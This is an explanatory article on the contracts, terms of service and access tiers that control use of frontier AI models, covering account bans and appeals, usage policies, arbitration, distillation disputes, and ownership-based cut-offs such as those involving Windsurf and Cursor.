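# Private and confidential agreements governing access to powerful AI systems

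## Access to AI systems and the agreements that control it

Access to an AI system is the permission and the practical ability to use it. A person who types a question into a public chat window has access, as do a government laboratory that tests a model before its release and a company that runs a full copy on its own computers. The developer, the company that trains the model, initially decides who gets which kind of access and on what terms.

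Most of those decisions take the form of private agreements, such as the terms a user accepts when opening an account, a contract with a business or a ministry, or a research agreement with a university. Legislation covers these arrangements only in part. An agreement is private when the parties make the rules for themselves, even if the text is public, as a chatbot's terms of service are. It is confidential when the parties have also promised to keep its contents, or sometimes its existence, secret.

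Deciding who can use a model matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A model that can help a bank's engineers find a security flaw can also help a thief find it. Developers therefore accept some risk of misuse if they give everyone access, but restricting access also excludes people with legitimate uses.

### Degrees of access

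*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes any grant of access by which part of the model is on offer, what the recipient may do with it, and which group the recipient belongs to. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes two kinds of control that developers can place on access. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop a user from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls.

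With a public chat service, the developer keeps almost all of both kinds of control. The model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the user sees only the answers. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor for abuse. These measures are usually called safeguards. The developer can also limit use, change the rules and close accounts.

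A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model. In the services agreement it was using in mid-2025, OpenAI gave businesses a non-exclusive right to build its models into their applications and offer those applications to others. OpenAI still ran the models, but the people using them through these applications were the businesses' users rather than its own. Shevlane reports that OpenAI dealt with this for its GPT-3 language models by sorting proposed uses into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case. It was wary of open-ended chatbots but would probably have approved a bot that answered only mathematics questions.

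Fine-tuning is further training on the customer's own examples, which changes how the model behaves. The developer can limit the customer's role to proposing the change, then vet the proposal, run the training and keep the resulting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Vetting is important because fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

Some customers need a model that will do what the public version refuses. A security team, for example, may want a working attack on its own network. The developer can relax the technical safeguards for these customers and rely instead on checking who the applicant is, approving a purpose and continuing to monitor use. Such vetted-access programmes also cover models withheld from the public altogether, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Approved users do not always know what they are allowed to do. Louise Marie Hurel mentions security researchers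 who were unsure what type of access they had received in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

Before release, developers give access to governments and to outside evaluators, who test a model but don't belong to its developer. The developer mainly controls how deep this access goes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes "black-box" access for minor updates and low-risk models, in which testers send inputs and read outputs with minimal background information. For releases with a large jump in ability, it proposes "grey-box" access, which gives testers a partial view of the model's inner workings and substantial background information. "White-box" access gives them a full view and comprehensive information. The model can stay on the developer's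 servers during testing, and the developer can still change it or hold it back until the release date.

A developer gives up the most control when it hands over a model's weights. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer, retrain it and pass it on. Shevlane lists technical safeguards, including licence keys that expire, encryption that cripples the model unless the user has a secret key, and models built to fail when someone retrains them, but calls the effort "an uphill struggle". The developer cannot see what the holder does with the model, and cannot recall weights once they are posted for download. Plans for a gradual release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

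Kembery and colleagues warn against placing these degrees of access on a single scale from closed to open, because the uses and risks of access do not rise in step with the number of components a developer shares. A tester with deep access to one model in a supervised setting may have far less freedom than a hobbyist who has downloaded the weights of a weaker one.

### Contracts, secrets and understandings

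A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, and it requires acceptance. Users now usually accept by ticking a box, clicking a button or just starting to use the service, and seldom by signing. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) state, "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms", and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 2025) also treat access as agreement. American courts ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms, and a click beside a visible link is better evidence of that than mere use.

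A contract can include other documents by naming them, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A person who accepts OpenAI's terms also promises to follow its usage policies, which list permitted and forbidden uses, and other guidelines it makes available. The main terms date from January 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* are part of them and prevail wherever the documents conflict, and they changed on 13 November 2026. The binding rules can therefore change even when the text the user originally accepted does not. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially hurt the user, while other changes take effect when posted.

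Breach is the failure to keep a promise in a contract, and termination ends the contract. A party can have a right to terminate without any breach. For example, OpenAI may close an account if the user broke the rules, or if it determines that the person's use could cause risk or harm to someone.

Someone outside a contract usually cannot enforce it, however much its performance matters to them, unless the parties meant to give them an enforceable right. OpenAI's terms, for example, let the company's affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors rely on the clause that limits liability. The terms give members of the public no comparable right, so somebody defrauded by a ChatGPT user cannot sue on the contract to make OpenAI apply its usage policy. They would need another legal basis, such as negligence or consumer law.

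A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training methods easily meet this definition. The law gives a remedy against theft and against leaks in breach of a duty, but not against a rival who discovers the same thing independently, and generally not against one who takes apart a lawfully acquired product to see how it works. Developers use contracts to prohibit some of what trade secret law allows. OpenAI's users, for instance, agree not to reverse engineer its models or use their output to develop competing ones.

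A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids a party from revealing specified information. It normally exempts information that is already public or that the law requires a person to disclose. A signatory who breaks the agreement may face damages or a court order. Companies routinely ask for signatures partly because the agreement helps the owner of a trade secret prove that it took "reasonable steps" to keep the information secret. If the agreement is itself secret, outsiders cannot tell that anyone is bound by it.

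Some arrangements between developers and governments are non-binding understandings rather than contracts. Each side states what it intends to do, and neither can sue if the other changes its mind. The US government seeks cooperation on these terms through the federal framework, a voluntary procedure for early access and review that it finished in August 2026 without publishing. Refusing can still have drawbacks for a developer. RUSI's commentary points out that close ties with Washington can bring a developer contracts, and that a government can sometimes compel what a company offers voluntarily.

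A statute binds people even if they never agreed to it. Legislatures normally pass statutes in public, and courts can review how officials use the powers that statutes give them. A statute can also override a contract. For example, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Europe Terms of Use* that consumers have statutory rights its terms cannot limit.

### How access became a tool of governance

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and wanted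 to learn from each model before releasing a larger one. By November they had found minimal evidence of misuse, but they acknowledged that this proved little, since watching public forums reveals almost nothing about what states are doing. Other researchers had also built similar models by then, so withholding the weights could do little more than delay access to this kind of model.

Meanwhile, four research groups, at Cornell, Oregon, Texas and the Middlebury Institute, studied the larger models early, through a signed agreement, a secure interface or both. OpenAI published a summary of the agreement, whose terms resemble much that came later. A partner could use the model only for approved internal research and could not pass it on. It had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Publication required OpenAI's approval,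 which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited". Either side could leave on 30 days' notice, and the agreement ended if a party did not cure a material breach within 30 days of written notice.

Shevlane named the approach that followed "structured access" and cited the hosted GPT-3 as an early example. In Shevlane's theory, a model is both information that people can copy and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information. GPT-2 did not qualify because OpenAI only chose which files to give away, a method Shevlane calls selective disclosure. The smaller models were worse for every use, including beneficial ones.

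One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies with products to sell. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives nobody a say over how others use it. Wide release may also favour people who already have power. Selling handcuffs to the public, for example, would not give everyone the power of arrest. This is a good argument against equating openness with democracy. But structured access still leaves the developer in charge unless somebody else intervenes, and Shevlane's remedy, a framework of regulation or independent standards, was only a proposal in 2022.

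Two years later Kembery and colleagues argued that access needed its own field of governance. Developers could give too much access, since nobody can retract downloaded weights or see who is using them. They could also give too little, leaving valuable applications unbuilt and safety researchers without the access they need for their work. There was little evidence on either side, and no major legislation at the time gave developers explicit guidance on which style of access to offer to whom. Kembery and colleagues wanted companies to publish their criteria for widening, narrowing and refusing access, perhaps in "Responsible Access Policies", and governments to consider how to help people who lose access they had come to depend on.

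### Four questions and a closed account

Hurel's concern in a RUSI commentary is that nobody has to answer for tiers of access, not that the tiers exist. Hurel asks who draws them up, whether they rest on criteria that anyone can read, and what a person who is shut out can do about it. These questions, along with the question of who is told, apply to any access arrangement, from a chatbot's terms to a classified procedure. An accountability gap exists where a decision affects people who cannot learn its basis, challenge it or obtain a remedy.

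The developer of an AI system decides whether to close a user's account, probably with software doing the initial screening. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish general grounds for cutting off a user's access. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of the company's usage policy, accounts created from unsupported locations and breaches of its terms of service. OpenAI gives similar grounds and adds suspected hacking and failure to complete an identity check. Neither list specifies how many violations lead to loss of access. OpenAI's European users have somewhat stronger protection, because their terms commit the company to "acting reasonably and objectively" when it makes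 the decision, words missing from the corresponding clause of its American terms.

OpenAI says it notifies the user by email, with a link for appeals. In Europe it also promises to make reasonable efforts, with exceptions, to notify users before termination so that they can export their data. In its American terms, it promises advance notice only when it closes an account for inactivity. A notice does not necessarily include reasons. In June 2026, rvarella, a user of OpenAI's forum, complained in *Account Deactivated* that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had shut accounts down. A reply in the thread confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and directed users who were still locked out to open a support ticket.

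A banned user's first recourse is to appeal to the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals, so the procedure does correct some mistakes. The number of appeals was about 3.5 per cent of the number of bans. Many of those who did not appeal may have been spammers with no case to make, but the figures do not show how many were ordinary users who gave up or never learned that they could appeal.

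A user's options in a dispute with OpenAI depend largely on where the user lives. An American customer who has not opted out of arbitration must generally take the dispute to private arbitration or a small claims court, alone rather than in a class action, and the terms cap the company's liability at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is greater. A European consumer can go to a local court under local law.

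Publicity sometimes works faster than these other routes. On 28 November 2026 a developer posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. The post spread widely, and Google said its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake, for reasons unrelated to AI use (Sharma, *A Google account ban just went viral*, 2026). Google also said that if someone misuses Antigravity or its Gemini models, it first warns them and then disables only the service concerned. It was expanding text-message verification so that more people could recover suspended accounts themselves.

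## Standard terms of service and usage policies

A user who wants to know whether an account closure was justified has to consult several documents, because no single one contains all the rules.

### The layers of documents

A ChatGPT account holder's main contract is OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI also requires users to follow its service terms, usage policies, and sharing and publication policy. It recommends reading the privacy policy but does not treat it as part of the contract. Anthropic's consumer contract has much the same structure. It includes the usage policy, a list of supported countries, and any supplemental terms Anthropic posts. Those supplemental terms prevail over the main terms for the service they cover.

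Businesses accept a separate set of terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the usage policy, the country list, the price page and a data processing addendum, which is an agreement on how the developer handles personal data on the customer's behalf. They also incorporate Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which take precedence over the main text if the two conflict. All of these documents are public, as are OpenAI's services agreement and data processing addendum for business customers, which appear on its *Terms & policies* page.

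Large customers can also negotiate their own terms. An order form typically records what the customer is buying and at what price, and an amendment signed by both sides can change the standard terms. A court would normally prefer the signed amendment to the wording it replaces. These negotiated documents are rarely public, so outsiders usually cannot tell what a particular bank or hospital has agreed to. Loyal Agents' *Enterprise Contract Stacks, Confidentiality, and Kovel* (2026) compares the published business contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but leaves out order forms, amendments, customer-specific security terms and private agreements on health data. It warns that negotiated terms may differ from the public ones. The reseller Carahsoft does publish one adapted version, the edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that applies to orders by US government bodies.

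An employer, as well as the AI provider, can control a person's access. If someone opens a ChatGPT account with a work email address, OpenAI may move it into the employer's business account, where an administrator can read its contents and remove the person's access. Anthropic reserves a similar right.

Universities can play the same role. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) looked at 15 schemes that give researchers seats, credits or computing power, and analysed the ten that met set criteria in September 2026. Each scheme's public terms were coded in two separate AI-assisted readings. Each reading found only three hidden institutional requirements, where Lavinda had expected many. Nine of the ten schemes stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and five to seven, depending on the reading, did not say who was liable for its use. In eight or nine, the terms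 did not clearly establish that a successful applicant could start the intended work without further approval from an institution. This last figure is uncertain because the two readings classified only half the schemes identically and the count includes unclear cases.

Lavinda calls the distance between an award and permission to use it the "authorization gap", and gives a personal example. The award was a workspace with 25 seats, but the university required staff to contact its IT service before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific information. The system issued a ticket, but Lavinda had received no substantive reply 18 days later. The case shows that a developer can count seats as awarded when nobody has permission to use them, though one participant's account cannot establish how common such delays are.

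### Who may join, and for what

OpenAI accepts users aged 13 and over, but those under 18 need a parent's permission. Anthropic's minimum age is 18, or higher where local law requires it. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that a privacy update of 8 July 2026 also allows Anthropic to ask consumers to confirm their age or identity. Both companies bar use in countries under US embargo and by people on sanctions lists. Anthropic goes further and forbids users from giving anyone access in breach of its policy on supported regions.

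Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits, among other things, developing weapons, breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorisation, deceiving voters, tracking people without their consent and generating sexually explicit content. It also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The policy allows some uses only under conditions. When Claude's output recommends whom to hire or how to treat a patient, a qualified person must review it first, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid any use of output about a person for hiring, credit, medical and similar decisions.

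*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compared five developers' terms as they stood in November 2025. It listed Anthropic's clauses, checked the other four companies' terms against them, and added any clauses that Anthropic's lacked. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 categories of rule, OpenAI's 13, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. These totals are skewed toward Anthropic and OpenAI because the categories came from those two companies' headings. The absence of a category also does not imply permission, since all five companies ban illegal activity in general terms.

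Prohibitions have to be enforced, so a longer list of them does not necessarily mean better protection. For example, xAI's terms prohibited sexual exploitation of children, yet users of its Grok chatbot produced at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children in roughly the two weeks after 25 December 2025, according to reporting that Davidson and colleagues cite.

Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned that the policies seem to prohibit legitimate research. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which, read literally, covers a good deal of social science. Psychologists often deceive participants with ethical approval, but rules against deception and impersonation make no clear exception for them. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a procedure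 for requesting it. Some clauses also hinder safety testing. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They have not interviewed researchers, so it is unknown how many projects these clauses have stopped.

### Changes, data and disputes

The American terms of OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on procedure than on forbidden uses.

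| | OpenAI, individuals | Anthropic, individuals | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if materially adverse, otherwise on posting | On posting or other notice; continued use counts as agreement | 30 days after posting or notice; at once if the law has changed |
| Training on customers' content | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out, with exceptions | No |
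| Grounds for suspension | Breach, legal necessity or risk of harm | Belief that the user broke the terms, or legal necessity | Reasonable belief in a breach, an attack, a legal bar or a material rise in costs |
| Limit on liability | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
| Disputes | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration in San Francisco (in Dublin for European customers) |

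OpenAI's arbitration clause first requires 60 days of informal negotiation. If that fails, a retired judge or a California lawyer decides the case, by video if possible. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Batching makes many small claims cheaper to handle, but it weakens the pressure that hundreds of separate fees would put on the company.

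Anthropic's consumer terms let users take disputes to court but require them to cover the company's losses and legal costs arising from their use of the service, which OpenAI requires only of businesses. Consumers also agree in advance that a court may order them to stop a forbidden use without proof of damage. Anthropic will defend business customers if a third party alleges that their paid use of the service, within its rules, infringes intellectual property.

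Google is harder to place in the table because its general terms cover everything from email to its Gemini chatbot. Davidson and colleagues had to assemble its rules from a generative AI policy and separate terms for its programming interfaces, and they found the result broad and vague. The May 2024 version of Google's general terms for American users assigns disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and contains no arbitration clause.

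Changes to terms can affect customers greatly even when they are given notice. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited the rules on high-risk uses to cases where a consumer sees the model's output. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for certain listed kinds of recommendation, including ranking job applicants or setting workers' pay. A company that screened applicants internally was arguably outside the old rules, but it now needs a qualified reviewer and must tell the applicants. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, part of an automated archive of company terms, dates the new text to 12 November 2026 and shows a copy captured three weeks earlier, so customers had some time to prepare. The change favours the applicants, who had no say in it and cannot enforce it under the contract.

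Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose whether the company could train on their chats, and lengthened retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Even when a user opts out, Anthropic still trains on conversations that the user rates with a thumbs up or down, and on those it flags for safety review. The company may also, at its own discretion, tell the police what a user types.

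Businesses can obtain tighter terms on data retention. According to Loyal Agents, Anthropic lets enterprise customers set their own retention periods, and Google offers zero retention for some of its cloud AI services. But individual models can have their own rules, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.

### Who carries the risk

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines these contracts from the perspective of a consumer in the European Union. It covers 21 documents governing Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, as archived on 6 November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service and resolved 86 differences with the help of an adjudicator experienced in legal terms.

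None of the six contracts clearly described the features a subscriber was paying for, and none guaranteed any level of quality. Every provider could change the service without notice, although all promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. Every contract made users responsible for the model's outputs as well as their own inputs. Pandit and colleagues consider this unworkable because the developer chooses the training data, adds hidden instructions to the user's request and controls the filters, while the user can only reword the request and try again.

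This is a fair criticism, though the clauses protect developers less than they seem to. A contract divides responsibility only between its parties, so the victim of a defamatory or infringing output can still sue the developer, who must then try to recover the cost from the user. Disclaimers of quality are also common in other software, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

The most unusual clause reviewed came from Mistral, the French company that develops Le Chat. It prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it, and Mistral did not say whether this applied to individual consumers. The EU's AI Act places reporting duties on companies, so a consumer who read the clause literally might stay silent about a danger that nobody else had reported.

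### From a blocked answer to a closed account

Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block or limit an answer before anyone looks at the account, though the company says a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Its Safeguards Team also runs detection and monitoring. If the team suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. According to ConductAtlas, the previous wording did not mention warnings.

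Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services made clear which violations lead to suspension and which to termination, and that only four offered any human involvement in the decision.

When Anthropic ends a consumer's subscription, it refunds the unused part unless it removed the consumer for breaking the terms. It may delete a removed consumer's data. Removed consumers may not return through a new account or someone else's, and anyone who lends them an account also breaks the rules. Anthropic reports its findings to the authorities in cases involving child sexual abuse.

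Business customers have more procedural protection. Before terminating their contract for a material breach, Anthropic must explain the breach and give them 30 days to fix it. But it can suspend them immediately, even over the conduct of a single end user, and promises only reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed. Suspending a company that has built an app on Claude could cut off all of the app's users, most of whom have no contract with Anthropic under which to appeal.

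### Whether the terms bind

People are usually bound by terms of service even if they never read them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court in California asked whether the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement. It refused to enforce terms that the site had mentioned in tiny grey type.

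American courts can also strike down grossly unfair terms, but they seldom use this power against bans on class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against such bans in consumer contracts.

European law regulates the content of terms more closely. Under the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The rest of the contract survives if it can work without that term. Pandit and colleagues single out terms that let the provider change the service without a valid reason, exclude remedies for poor performance or judge its own compliance. An annex to the directive lists terms like these as possibly unfair, so a court would still have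 to weigh each one. Pandit and colleagues' strongest example is DeepSeek, which applied only Chinese law to its European consumers. The directive does not protect businesses, even sole traders with no more bargaining power than a consumer.

Breaking the terms is ordinarily a breach of contract, not a crime. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the statute by searching a licence-plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The government had argued that his improper purpose was enough, a reading the court said would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The court left open whether a contract alone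 can put part of a system off limits.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned a company, hiQ, that collected public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. In 2022 an appeals court found that this probably did not violate the hacking statute, since anyone could view the pages without a password. Months later a trial court still held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

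By this reasoning, a subscriber who asks Claude or ChatGPT a forbidden question probably does not commit computer fraud. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban faces a greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook had expressly told it to stop and blocked it. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is harder to classify, because the person has permission to use the system but is evading a technical barrier within it. Using the output for fraud or theft remains a crime under other laws in any case.

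### How much discretion developers need

Developers have good reasons to keep some discretion over their terms and how they enforce them. Anthropic says that advance notice may not be feasible when it has to prevent abuse, meet a legal requirement or fix a security problem. A spammer given 30 days' notice could keep sending spam during that time, and if a developer published a threshold of three violations, abusers would know they could commit two without penalty. Models also gain abilities that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Anthropic says it would not offer the service without limits on its liability. Without such limits, one error could cost a developer far more than the user paid for a subscription.

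Users object that they cannot follow rules if they cannot predict how a developer will apply them, and cannot contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. A developer could address much of this objection and still act quickly. It could suspend an account first, then explain which rule it applied and have a person review the appeal, withholding only details that would help someone evade detection. Anthropic already promises businesses an explanation before terminating them for breach, so it must not think giving reasons is always dangerous. The refund rule is harder to defend on safety grounds. A subscriber can lose months of prepaid access without a refund if Anthropic believes they broke the terms, and keeping the money does little to prevent abuse.

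## Agreements with competitors, cloud companies and investors

A company that has built its product on another company's model has more to lose from being cut off than a chatbot subscriber, who can often switch to another service the same day. Its supplier may also be a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell coding assistants and supply models to other companies that sell their own. Contracts between such companies cover what a customer may build, who may own the customer and when the supplier can end access. Cloud companies and investors sign separate agreements with developers, and some of these agreements let them use or resell a developer's model.

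### Bans on building competitors

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's narrower restriction forbids businesses to use output to develop competing models. OpenAI has allowed exceptions for fine-tuning its own models and for models that sort or classify data, provided the customer does not distribute them. Read literally, Anthropic's terms could forbid customers to build coding assistants with Claude, since Anthropic sells its own, Claude Code. Anthropic supplies many companies that sell coding assistants anyway, so in practice it chooses which competitors to tolerate.

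According to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (1 August 2025), Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access that week for breaking its terms. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's next model. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models, including on safety. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But a developer that measures how well a rival's model writes code also learns where its own model needs work, and the terms leave Anthropic to decide when testing becomes competition.

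### Distillation and how developers detect it

Developers worry most about competing models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them, without needing the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when others distil their models without permission.

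In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the activity to the developers through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. An ordinary request for help with a coding problem becomes suspicious when it is one of thousands of similar requests from accounts that share payment methods, are active at the same hours and concentrate on the few skills a rival would most want to copy. Some of the traffic came through proxy services, which resell access and replace each account that Anthropic bans.

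These signs can also point to the wrong people. A university laboratory testing a model may send it thousands of repetitive automated questions, and only the developer has the logs that could settle the matter. Evidence from the finished model is weaker still. In late 2024, DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but text written by ChatGPT is so common online that a model could learn to do this from ordinary web pages.

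A developer that suspects distillation can close the accounts involved and make further attempts harder. OpenAI asks organisations to verify their identity before they use some of its more advanced models through the API. It also shows users a summary of its reasoning models' working instead of the full text. When it introduced this practice in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason.

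The US government has taken up the developers' complaint. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

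The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard, but that does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service. Chinese companies are not the only ones accused. OpenAI says that Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had broken OpenAI's terms, and links to a report that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data.

### Contract without copyright

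A developer that sues over distillation would probably have to rely on the customer's promise not to train a competitor, because a copyright claim is unlikely to succeed. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the US Copyright Office says that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the output. OpenAI's terms also transfer any rights it has in the output to the user.

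It is uncertain whether such a promise is enforceable, because contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, even though nobody held copyright in the listings. The court reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics under licence, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. A different appeals court took a stricter view and held that copyright law overrode the claim.

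A developer could argue that its own clause is different because it restricts competition rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley are sceptical in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They think bans on competing models are even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, and point out that no developer had yet sought damages or a court order for a breach of either. They partly welcome this, because enforcement would let developers create something like copyright where Congress chose not to.

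Even an enforceable promise has limits. A company that finds a collection of Claude's answers online and trains on it has promised Anthropic nothing, and an American judgment may be hard to collect from a company in Beijing. Trade secret law could help in some cases. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer can stop serving a customer without facing these legal doubts, so developers enforce their terms mainly by closing accounts.

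### Restrictions by country and ownership

Anthropic has long refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese groups could still buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. These include any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

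Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance military projects or distil their own models. The rule went further than US export controls, which focused on chips. An executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", though it also kept Claude from potential rivals.

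A company in Singapore with a Chinese majority shareholder loses access under this rule even if all its staff and customers are outside China and it has done nothing wrong. The threshold can be hard to apply because owners can conceal their stakes through chains of holding companies, and a shareholder with less than half the shares may still control the company through special voting rights.

A cloud company may also follow different rules from the developer whose model it sells. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, including China, in July 2024. Microsoft said at the time that its eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service.

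### When a customer changes hands

Ownership can also matter when the new owner is American. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a coding tool, for $3 billion. Windsurf had less than five days' notice, according to Particle News, and said it had been willing to pay for full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was short of computing power and was reserving it for lasting partners, and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Users could still use Claude in Windsurf through their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. Cognition announced that the tool again had full access to Claude, which suggests that the prospective owner mattered more than the shortage of computing power.

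The dispute over Cursor, another coding tool, was similar but left customers more time. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor was already offering a Grok model it had built with SpaceX's AI division. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then.

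OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that a custom contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns or runs the customer. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. It was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and because of Musk's admission about xAI. OpenAI also said it had to take particular care with its forthcoming model, Astra, given its advanced capabilities. According to Business Today (2026), Cursor stressed that it had been one of OpenAI's first users and was trying to resolve the dispute.

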